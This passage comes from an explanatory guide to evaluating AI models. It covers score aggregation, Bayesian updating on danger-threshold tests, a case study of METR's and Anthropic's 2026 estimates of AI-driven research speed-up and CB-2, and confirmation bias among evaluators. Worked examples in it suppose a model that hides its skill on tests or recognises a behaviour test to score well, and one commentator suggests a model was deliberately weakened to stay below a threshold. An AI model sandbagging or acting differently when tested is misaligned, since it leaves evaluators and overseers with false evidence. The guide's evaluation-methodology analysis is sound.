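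However, a single exception can make a large group mixed. When Mansouri and Arai predicted that each new compound would have the most common SR-p53 result in its group, they were wrong only 1.19% of the time. But this low error rate is weak evidence that the seven tests were informative, because one of the two SR-p53 results is rare and always guessing the common one would also have been right nearly every time. By their measure, even the best possible use of the seven tests left 85% of the errors that such guessing would make.

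Whether the remaining errors matter depends on their cost. The researchers tried measuring SR-p53 for every compound except those in groups with at least 50 known compounds that all had the same SR-p53 result. The error rate fell to 0.027%, but they could skip the extra test for only 0.66% of the compounds. They calculated that this approach would be worthwhile if an extra test cost less than 1.18% as much as a wrong decision.

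The case for another measurement was much stronger in JARVIS, a collection of data on materials. The researchers used predicted formation energy to decide whether each material's band gap met a threshold. These decisions were wrong for 20.3% of the materials, and measuring the band gap in doubtful cases reduced the error rate to 0.128%. The extra measurements would therefore be worth making even if each one counted as a fifth of a wrong decision.

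None of these candidates is a language model. The paper also includes a small experiment with eight image classifiers. For a median of 22.7% of cases, the results on clean images weren't enough to tell whether a classifier would still be right after the image was blurred or otherwise damaged. An evaluation team can apply the same idea by asking whether two models with identical results on its suite could still deserve different release decisions. If one of them might leak confidential files and no test covers leaks, the suite is incomplete for that decision, even if the scores are high.

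### When to average and when to keep scores separate

Averages are still useful. Oh accepts that an engineer with a deadline can reasonably choose the model with the best mean, and objects only when someone presents that mean as proof of broad superiority. A weighted mean can be more useful if the team knows how people will use the model. Suppose half of the expected tasks resemble test 5 and the rest are split evenly among the other four. The weighted means are then 60 for A, 62 for C and 68 for B, which reverses the ranking by unweighted mean.

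Averaging also reduces the effect of chance, whereas taking the worst score increases it. Suppose B's true score is 68 on all five tests, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard error of two points. The standard error of B's mean is only about 0.9 points. But B's worst score will average about 65.7, because at least one of the five will probably be low by chance. With 50 such tests, it would average about 63.5. A team that uses the worst score should therefore retest the weakest area before rejecting a model, and shouldn't compare worst scores from suites of very different sizes.

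Scores should stay separate when nobody can justify how to weight them against each other. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) measured the accuracy, response time and memory use of seven openly available models on four reasoning benchmarks. Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the best weighted accuracy, 0.776, but the smaller Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.758 and needed less memory. A hospital limited to its own modest computers might sensibly choose the smaller model, while a company with plenty of memory would have little reason to do so. A single score that included memory would have to give it the same weight for both.

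In such cases the team can drop any model that another model matches or beats on every measure, then let the people who know the deployment choose among the rest. A, B and C would all remain after this step. The team may not need to choose just one model. If it could send each kind of task to whichever model is best at it, the mean score would be 82.4, compared with 72 for A alone. Real gains may be smaller, and Manik and Wang found only modest room for improvement from combining their models this way.

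Results from blocking tests should also stay separate, because a gain on another test could hide a failure in the average.

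## Judging whether a danger threshold has been crossed

Results on dangerous capabilities also stay out of the average, because the developer has to decide separately whether the model has crossed each danger threshold. The evidence is often too weak for a clear yes or no, so the decision can depend on who has to prove what.

### Crossed, not crossed or not ruled out

Suppose a developer has promised new safeguards once its research is going twice as fast as it used to, and it estimates the speed-up with a 95% confidence interval. An interval from 2.2 to 2.9 shows that the developer has crossed the threshold, and an interval from 1.2 to 1.7 shows that it hasn't. An interval from 1.6 to 2.3 includes 2, so the developer can neither confirm nor rule out a crossing. A threshold defined in words allows the same three conclusions, but people have to judge which one fits.

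A developer who says a model is below a threshold needs evidence, including evidence that the tests would probably have caught a crossing. A critic who says the model is definitely above the threshold also needs evidence. Saying that nobody can rule out a crossing requires much less evidence, because bad tests alone can make that true.

When results are unclear, the developer's rule determines whether it adds safeguards. A developer that adds them only after someone has shown that the model crossed the threshold may never have to add any if its tests are poor. If the rule instead requires safeguards unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold, poor tests cost the developer money, which gives it a reason to improve them.

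Neither rule has to require certainty. Suppose that leaving out safeguards a model needs is nine times as harmful as adding safeguards it doesn't need. The developer should then add them whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 10%, since at exactly 10% the expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). The team needs at least a rough estimate of that chance to use a rule like this.

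### How far a result should move the estimate

Before testing a new model, a team might put the chance that it has crossed a threshold at 20%, based on earlier models and how much the new one has improved in general. Suppose the test would reveal a crossing 60% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a result is how much more probable that result is if the model has crossed than if it hasn't. For a positive result it is 0.6/0.1, or 6, and for a negative result it is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The team updates its estimate with

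$$\text{odds after the result} = \text{odds before the result} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The odds are the chance that the model has crossed the threshold divided by the chance that it hasn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.44, which lowers them to 0.11, or a chance of about 10%.

| Results | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of a crossing |
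|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 1 | 20% |
| One negative | 0.44 | 10% |
| Two independent negatives | 0.20 | 5% |
| Two negatives from tests with the same weakness | 0.44 | 10% |
| One positive | 6 | 60% |
| One positive and one negative, independent | 2.7 | 40% |

One positive and one negative result on these tests together double the chance that the model has crossed the danger threshold, because the positive result is stronger evidence than the negative one.

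Two tests are independent here if missing a crossing on one doesn't make a miss on the other more likely. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, it adds no information, and the chance that the model has crossed the threshold stays at 10%, as it was after one negative result. Most pairs of tests are somewhere in between. Suppose a model that has crossed the threshold hides its skill 30% of the time, which makes both tests miss the crossing, and each test still misses 40% of crossings overall. Two negative results then leave a chance of about 9%, only slightly lower than after one.

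One negative result from a better test can be stronger evidence than several from a weaker one. If better elicitation let the team catch 95% of crossings, a single negative result would leave about a 1.4% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, compared with 2.1% after three independent negatives from the original test.

People who agree on how accurate a test is can still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold if they started with different estimates. After one negative result, someone who put the probability at 50% will lower it to 31%, while someone who put it at 5% will lower it to about 2%. It helps to know whether people disagree about the test or about their starting estimates, because improving the test won't quickly settle the second kind of disagreement.

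### Whether AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number, a doubling in the rate of progress, but people still disputed in 2026 whether the company had reached it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but that hasn't happened yet. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves), by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

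In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR noted that much of the evidence was unpublished, including a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

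Anthropic's August risk report still rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found noticeably less conviction in that rating because the best task-based tests had become saturated. This presumably made estimates of how much AI speeds up research more important.

The public version of the August report described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly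 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

That criticism is fair. Both phrases fit an estimate of 1.97, but a reader who sees only "not yet by a factor of 2" will assume that Anthropic has ruled out a crossing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both findings can be true because an early warning should come before the catastrophe.

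#### METR's estimate

METR published that review on 5 November together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

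The main published number comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index described in the previous section. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas gives the example of an index that rises by 15 points a year and then by 30, which would mean the rate had doubled. METR estimated that the actual rate had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Thomas adds that the estimate varies even more with the choice of method.

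The estimates in Anthropic's system cards had been lower than METR's. The figure was at least 1.5 in the card for Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that there were three such models, whose training runs finished between July and October.

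The unreleased models make it easier to distinguish a single jump from a lasting change. As thezvi points out, with only public models, someone could argue that Mythos was one large step and that the usual rate of progress hadn't changed. A single step raises the average for that year but gives no reason to expect fast progress the next year. By November, Anthropic had decided that a change of slope fitted its scores better than the one-time jump it had previously reported.

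METR also gave reasons its estimate might be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. If a fair baseline were 10% faster than the one METR used, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.7. But Infobae reports that METR might be underestimating the speed-up if automating more research tasks accelerates progress further.

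Wider testing won't necessarily narrow the range. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later post about public models, also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

#### What the staff polls add

Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

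Cotra finds the figure of 12 less strange than it looks. Progress depends partly on training compute, which hasn't sped up in the same way, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Those improvements depend on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

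The polls are therefore roughly what one would expect if progress had doubled. Their weight as evidence also depends on how likely staff would be to answer 12 if progress had sped up by a smaller factor, such as 1.3. If enthusiastic employees would give much the same answer in both cases, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and METR is right to give the polls almost no weight.

People's prior expectations also affected how they interpreted the report. thezvi mentions that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. thezvi, who had already expected rapid progress, says he changed his mind only slightly.

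#### Two statements within two days

Anthropic released the next models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to figures thezvi quotes from the system card, progress was 1.88 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28). Anthropic had fitted the trend 100 times, presumably to varied samples of the data, and 32 of the fits showed progress at least twice as fast. Anthropic nevertheless stated that it did not believe internal use of the model had doubled the speed of its research.

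thezvi objected that nobody could say this with confidence on such figures. He is right that they don't rule out a crossing. But 32% isn't quite the chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because refitting the trend can't show whether the index measures the right thing or whether the baseline is fair. The figures of 1.88 and 1.9 also do little to confirm each other. Both come from the AECI and include some of the same models, so a fault in the index would affect both.

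Anthropic's statement may also have concerned AI's own contribution to the acceleration rather than the total. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast overall and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that share, AI alone would double progress only when the overall factor reached 2.25. Anthropic's policy requires only that overall progress has doubled and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so a developer who waits until AI alone has doubled progress is using a higher threshold than the policy does.

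The policy also covers models that could fully replace the research staff. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't do this, but was uncertain. The model did solve most of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had to describe its business and risks in a filing called an S-1. Cotra reports that in early November the filing said Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to thezvi, Anthropic updated the filing the day after the release of Mythos 5.2 to say it had met the threshold. The company based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

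The filing and the system card don't strictly contradict each other, since the card's statement was about a current model and the policy also counts expected progress. But someone who read only the card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position. Anthropic also admits in the filing that it has in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it happened, which is a good reason to act on a forecast instead of waiting for the index to pass 2.

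Cotra and thezvi both think that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold based on observed progress alone. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be, because both rely on METR's report. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the project or see the unredacted version.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In the same statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a company analysis "in the coming weeks", including where Anthropic stood relative to its policy.

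Based on the published figures alone, "cannot rule out" is the best description of the observed rate, because the estimates are close to 2 and the uncertainty extends well above and below that. METR also saw evidence that Anthropic redacted, which might justify a firmer answer, but outsiders can't tell in which direction.

### The second chemical and biological threshold

CB-2 has no comparable index, so Anthropic has to judge whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist for a well-resourced team. In September, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, although it had reached the lower threshold, CB-1.

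For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic relied partly on the team trial in which tool problems had made the low scores hard to interpret. Its two scenarios involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare-earth elements. Some of the results thezvi quotes from the card look alarming and others look reassuring.

| Result for Mythos 5.2 | Points towards | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | Crossing | A well-resourced team can wait 15 days |
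| 27 of 32 participants said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without it | Crossing | This is opinion, and the deadline was short |
| No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Not crossing | Teams had serious problems with their tools |
| The model made pervasive errors of judgement | Not crossing | A skilled team might correct some of them |

The two alarming results are mostly about time. A model that does months of reading in an afternoon would save a team many working days, but CB-2 is about expertise that only a few hundred people may have. Participants would probably give the same answers about a model that was only an excellent research assistant, so the likelihood ratio for CB-2 is not much above 1. The increase from 8.4 to 15 days is still a reason to watch the trend.

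Anthropic seems to have based its verdict mainly on Mythos's errors of judgement. Mythos overestimated how new its ideas were, cited papers that were only superficially relevant, and was poor at judging which technical details mattered. Anthropic still described it as highly capable at reviewing literature and at computational analysis. Giving more weight to judgement is sensible, because a team that already has money and competent staff would want a world-leading specialist mainly for their judgement.

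The low feasibility scores are harder to interpret. Suppose a model past CB-2 would score this badly only 10% of the time with working tools, and a model below CB-2 would do so 90% of the time. If the chance of a crossing was 20% beforehand, the low scores would reduce it to about 3%. If tool failures made a model past CB-2 score this badly 40% of the time, the same scores would reduce the chance only to 10%. It would also help to know how a world-leading specialist would score on the same task with the same deadline, because the model's score would not be reassuring if specialists also got a 3.

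thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, and thinks the chance that such a modest improvement was enough is small. He is less confident that this kind of trial will reveal a sudden improvement in a later model before it matters. The disagreement over CB-2 is therefore much narrower than the one over research speed, where Anthropic's own estimate was within 0.12 of the threshold.

### What result would change the verdict

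thezvi objects to Anthropic deciding by feel, even when he agrees with the verdict. He wants to know what higher score would have put Mythos 5.2 past CB-2, and he asks the same about hacking. The model nearly saturated one test of writing exploits and solved 341 of 869 tasks on another, some of which are unsolvable. Anthropic still judged that the model could not carry out cyber operations completely autonomously while developing new kinds of attack. Anthropic may well be right, but nobody outside the company can say whether solving 500 tasks would have changed its judgment.

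This is partly a question of logic. In the example that starts with a 20% chance of a crossing, the team has a 20% chance of getting a positive result and an 80% chance of getting a negative one. The positive result would raise the estimate to 60%, and the negative result would lower it to 10%. The average, weighted by how likely each result is, is 20% again:

$$0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 20\%$$

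In any test, one result can lower the estimate only if another possible result would have raised it. If Anthropic would have judged Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2 whatever the feasibility scores were, the low scores aren't evidence for its judgement.

METR's objection to the February risk report was similar. It only had to show that the survey and the argument gave little support for the report's conclusion, not that the conclusion was false. METR later agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so a developer can be right about the risk even when reviewers find fault with its reasoning. Readers who have only the reasoning can't tell those cases from ones where the developer is wrong.

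Developers have good reasons not to base the decision on one number. Tests become outdated, as Anthropic's best tests of automated research did, and it is hard to know how often a test would detect that a model had crossed the threshold. Measuring that directly would require models already known to be past the threshold, and for CB-2 there may be none. Human trials can also reveal weaknesses, such as poor judgement, that the scoring doesn't cover.

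A fixed threshold also gives a developer a reason to keep a model just below it. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model, and thezvi finds it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model on purpose to stay under a factor of 2. He offers no direct evidence, and an early version can differ from the released one for many other reasons.

METR's conclusion about the speed-up was also a holistic judgement. Brinsa describes it as the view of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, and they drew on interviews and internal data as well as the index. But METR gave a range and explained what could make its estimate too high or too low. Anthropic could do something similar for CB-2, for example by saying before a trial that a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 would put the model past the threshold unless reviewers found a specific fault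 in the grading. Anthropic would still be using judgement but would have to explain any change of mind.

When updates are small, evaluators can also miss the point at which their verdict should change. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic argued that misalignment risk was low by looking at what had changed since earlier models. It acknowledged that stronger capabilities had weakened some of the supporting claims, but said the remaining claims were more than enough to support its conclusions. That is a good answer if the remaining claims are independent, but if several depend on the same monitoring system, one failure could undermine them all. thezvi accepts the argument for now, but worries that Anthropic could keep dismissing small changes long after the original case has stopped being convincing.

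## Confirmation bias in reading test results

Anthropic had no index or pass mark for deciding whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had crossed CB-2, so the decision required judgement. People who make such judgements usually prefer one outcome. Many members of a release team, for example, have worked on the model for months and want it launched. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or wants, and it can affect people who are trying to be fair.

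A team can show confirmation bias in at least four ways. It can choose tests it expects the model to pass, give passes more weight than failures, look for faults only in results it dislikes, or publish a favourable selection of results. A team that avoids one of these habits can still have another. Different people may be responsible for different habits, since the engineers who choose the tests often have little say over the launch announcement.

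### Ten results under different habits

Suppose a team starts with even odds that a model is acceptable. It runs ten independent tests and gets five passes and five failures. Each pass doubles the odds and each failure halves them (likelihood ratios of 2 and 0.5), so the results cancel out and the chance that the model is acceptable stays at 50%.

Now suppose someone finds a reason to doubt each failure. One test had a strangely worded prompt, another ran on a slow server, and so on. Nobody throws a failure out, but each one now multiplies the odds by 0.8 instead of 0.5:

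$$2^5 \times 0.8^5 = 32 \times 0.328 \approx 10.5$$

Odds of 10.5 to 1 equal a probability of about 91%. Each discount looked modest, and the team can truthfully say it took every failure into account.

The other habits can do as much damage to the same ten results.

| What the team does | Final odds | Chance that the model is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Takes all ten results at face value | 1 | 50% |
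| Discounts each failure to 0.8 | 10.5 | 91% |
| Checks only the failures and discards two as faulty | 4 | 80% |
| Adds five tests that almost any model would pass, and counts each pass as a doubling | 32 | 97% |
| Shows a reader only the five passes | 32 | 97% |

The team that discarded two failures may have been right about both. But if it had checked the passes just as carefully and discarded two of those as well, the chance would have gone back to 50%.

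The five easy tests should have counted for very little. If an acceptable model is only 5% more likely to pass each one than an unacceptable model, five passes raise the chance that the model is acceptable from 50% to about 56%. A team that publishes only the passes misleads the reader, though its own estimate may still be 50%.

### Choosing tests that the model will pass

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports the best-known experiment on how people choose tests. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover it, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

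Only six students got the rule right the first time they announced one. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced any. One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, and finally 1, 3, 5. Wason said yes each time, and she concluded that the rule was to keep adding two. All four sets fitted both her rule and the real one, so they couldn't help her tell the two apart. She needed to try a set that broke her rule, such as 1, 2, 3. Wason would have said yes to that too, and she would have known her rule was wrong.

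The successful students tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, compared with 3.7 for those who got it wrong. The successful students also tried more sets that conflicted with the ideas they had written down than sets that agreed with them. Their ratio of conflicting to agreeing sets averaged 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the unsuccessful students.

After learning that their first rule was wrong, ten students announced the correct rule on their second attempt. But in just over half of cases, the next set a student tried after a wrong announcement still fitted the rule Wason had rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently thinking it was new.

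The students had nothing to gain if the rule was "add two", so people can choose uninformative tests without wanting a particular answer. A team with no stake in a launch could make the same mistake. Still, the experiment probably exaggerates how often this happens in ordinary work, because people who see 2, 4, 6 tend to guess too narrow a rule. Wason also considered that some students may have expected only one possible answer, as in the number puzzles they already knew.

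An evaluation team could repeat the mistake by training a model to refuse requests for malware and then testing it on requests worded like those in the training data. A perfect score would be consistent with the claim that the model refuses to write malware, but also with the much weaker claim that it refuses requests that look familiar. Testing requests in other languages, or requests split into several innocent-looking steps, could distinguish between these claims. In 1994, Barbee Teasley and colleagues reported a similar habit among software testers, who favoured inputs the program was supposed to handle. Expertise weakened the habit but did not remove it.

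#### When looking for confirmation is efficient

In 1987 the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that people in Wason's task were using a strategy that often works well. In this "positive test strategy," people try cases where their guess predicts a yes. It failed in Wason's task because the students' guesses were usually narrower than the real rule, so nearly every such case got a yes. If a guess is too broad, or only partly overlaps with the truth, some of these cases will get a no, which refutes the guess.

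Positive tests are especially efficient for rare problems. Suppose 10,000 out of a million possible prompts make a model leak confidential data. The team suspects 10,000 prompts that ask for a translation, but only half of those cause a leak, and the other 5,000 leaks come from prompts outside the group. A random prompt from the suspected group has a 50% chance of refuting the team's theory by not causing a leak, while one from outside the group has only about a 0.5% chance of refuting it by causing one (5,000 out of 990,000). The positive test is therefore about a hundred times more likely to refute the theory.

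The team would still not know about the other 5,000 leaks. Positive tests can show that a theory covers too much, but not that it covers too little, and in safety work the missed failures are often the most harmful. Klayman and Ha's argument is therefore a good defence of testing suspected weaknesses first, but a much weaker defence of testing only where the team expects the model to do well.

People can look for contrary evidence in some tasks. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students who only had to assess a hypothesis consistently tried to disprove it, but they used another strategy when they also had to come up with it. In a further experiment, the choice of strategy seemed to depend partly on how desirable the possible outcomes were, which is less encouraging for a release team because it cares a great deal about the outcome.

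### Judging unwelcome evidence more harshly

Even when a team has chosen good tests, its members may judge the results by different standards. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, studied this with students who had strong views about the death penalty. They picked 24 supporters and 24 opponents from 151 Stanford undergraduates who answered a survey.

Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain the results. The students rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8.

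| Finding of the study | Average rating by supporters | Average rating by opponents |
|---|---|---|
| The death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| The death penalty does not deter murder | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Supporters rated the study they agreed with 3.1 points higher than the other one. Opponents also favored the study they agreed with, by 1.8 points, although they weren't impressed by either.

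The students gave their reactions in two stages, which may help explain the gap. At first they saw only a study's main result, and both groups reported moving slightly towards it. Supporters who saw the unwelcome result reported becoming less favourable to the death penalty, by 0.7 points on average. After reading about the study's methods, the criticisms of it and the researchers' replies, they reported being 0.7 points more favourable than before they saw the study. The details had apparently given them reasons to reject the result. Edwards (1996) discusses the same explanation, that people scrutinise arguments they disagree with but accept agreeable ones at face value.

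A team with thousands of pages of transcripts can nearly always find something odd in a failed run, and would often find something just as odd in a successful one if it looked. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified had this limitation because it covered only the tasks that models often failed. It was well suited to finding tests that rejected correct solutions, but was likely to miss tests that accepted bad ones.

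#### What later studies confirmed

The experiment by Lord and colleagues became famous for another finding, which has held up less well. The same mixed evidence seemed to drive supporters and opponents of the death penalty further apart. By the end, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to it, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable.

But the students were reporting how their own attitudes had changed, which people may not do accurately. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies and again found substantial bias in how people judged essays, as well as polarisation in their self-reported attitudes. According to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, studies that measured attitudes directly did not find polarisation, and if anything, people's attitudes moved closer together. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects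 of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarisation happens but is infrequent.

The original experiment also had no comparison group, since every student read mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, addressed this by randomly giving people different combinations of favourable, unfavourable and inconclusive studies. For 118 people who got one favourable and one unfavourable study, as in 1979, Guess and Coppock found almost the same bias in the ratings. Supporters rated the study they agreed with 3.2 points higher, and opponents did so by 2.8 points. Both groups also reported that they had become more extreme. (The two-stage pattern was less clear this time, because neither group moved towards the unwelcome finding when it had seen only the result.)

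Comparing the randomly assigned groups gave a different result. The experiment had 686 participants, a figure that *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects from the original 683. On a seven-point scale, both supporters and opponents who read two studies in favour of deterrence ended up believing in it about one point more than those who read two studies against it. Their opinions of the death penalty itself also moved in the direction of the evidence, but by less, about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

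People can therefore complain about an unwelcome study and still learn from it. On an evaluation team, someone who criticises a failed test isn't necessarily ignoring the failure. Comparing their confidence in the model before and after the result is more informative. The participants in these experiments had no product to launch, though, so a release team might be more stubborn.

#### Scientists judging other scientists

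Professional training doesn't remove the difference in ratings. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) ran an experiment with 297 advanced science graduate students, then surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated the quality of research reports higher when the conclusions matched their own beliefs. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs.

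This study is probably closer to an evaluation team's situation than the death-penalty experiments are, because its participants knew how to judge research. But it doesn't show whether they were wrong to judge the reports as they did. A physicist, for example, should doubt a study that reports a machine creating energy from nothing.

### When a discount is justified

The physicist's reasoning can also apply to AI tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a test is broken, in which case every model fails it. If the test works, 5% of acceptable models and 80% of unacceptable models fail it. An optimist and a sceptic agree on all of this but start with different opinions of a model, which then fails the test.

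| Estimate | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Model is acceptable, before the failure | 90% | 30% |
| Model is acceptable, after the failure | 72% | 11% |
| Test is broken, before the failure | 20% | 20% |
| Test is broken, after the failure | 67% | 30% |

The optimist now thinks the test is probably broken and the sceptic thinks it probably isn't, although neither has made a mistake. Someone who saw only their opinions of the test might accuse both of bias, but both have also lowered their opinions of the model.

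The optimist would be wrong to decide that the test was probably broken, ignore the failure and stay at 90%. His high opinion of the model would then count twice, once as his starting point and again as a reason to dismiss the evidence against it. He can go back to 90% only if he inspects the test and finds that it was broken.

People who see the same result can have good reasons to change their beliefs in opposite directions. Jern, Chang and Kemp argued in 2014 that this can happen when people disagree about something else that affects what the result means. Guess and Coppock likewise note that Bayesian reasoning allows it if people disagree about how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis.

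A perfect score on a behaviour test could move two evaluators' beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose they agree that a well-behaved model would get a perfect score 60% of the time. One thinks that a badly behaved model would do so only 10% of the time, so the score multiplies her odds that the model is well behaved by six. The other thinks that a badly behaved model would recognise the test and get a perfect score 90% of the time, so the same score lowers his odds by a third. Neither is being stubborn, and they could start to resolve their disagreement by finding out how often models recognise this test.

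#### A test for discounts

A team that discounts failures can check the discount by working out what it implies about passes. In the example with ten results, each pass doubled the odds that the model was acceptable, and each discounted failure multiplied them by 0.8. Both numbers can be right only if acceptable models fail each test two thirds of the time and unacceptable models fail it five sixths of the time. The likelihood ratio is then (2/3)/(5/6), or 0.8, for a failure and (1/3)/(1/6), or 2, for a pass.

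The team can check this against its records. If earlier models that turned out to be acceptable failed the tests about two thirds of the time, the discount was justified and the five passes were impressive. If those models usually passed, the team has no basis for treating failures so lightly. The records may cover only a few earlier models, but even a few would show whether a two-thirds failure rate is plausible.

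Teams more often say that a test is unreliable. But if a test sometimes gives random results, its passes become less informative as well as its failures. In the ten-result example, enough noise to weaken a failure from 0.5 to 0.8 would also weaken a pass from 2 to 1.25, so five passes and five failures would still leave the chance at 50%.

Some faults affect only one kind of result. A server crash can turn a pass into a failure but will rarely do the reverse, so a team may reasonably discount failures from runs that crashed. It should then do so for every model, including the older baseline model, and keep counting failures from runs that didn't crash.

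A team without records can still ask whether it would have accepted the same objection to the opposite result. Anthropic's influence-campaign results raise this question because Anthropic included the caveat about simulated people with the alarming score for Mythos 5.1 but not with the reassuring score for Opus 5. This doesn't prove bias, since Anthropic may have thought a low score needed less explanation.

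If a team dismisses expert testers' doubts because they are vague, it should give no more weight to equally vague praise. OpenAI overrode expert testers' impressions when it released the GPT-4o update in April 2025.

### What developers choose to publish

Outsiders usually can't watch a team judge its results, but they can see what it publishes. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. Even the most popular benchmark, a set of competition maths problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, so readers often had little basis for comparing two models.

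Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or agentic skill, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers tested their own models on 36 benchmarks that they had fully or partly created.

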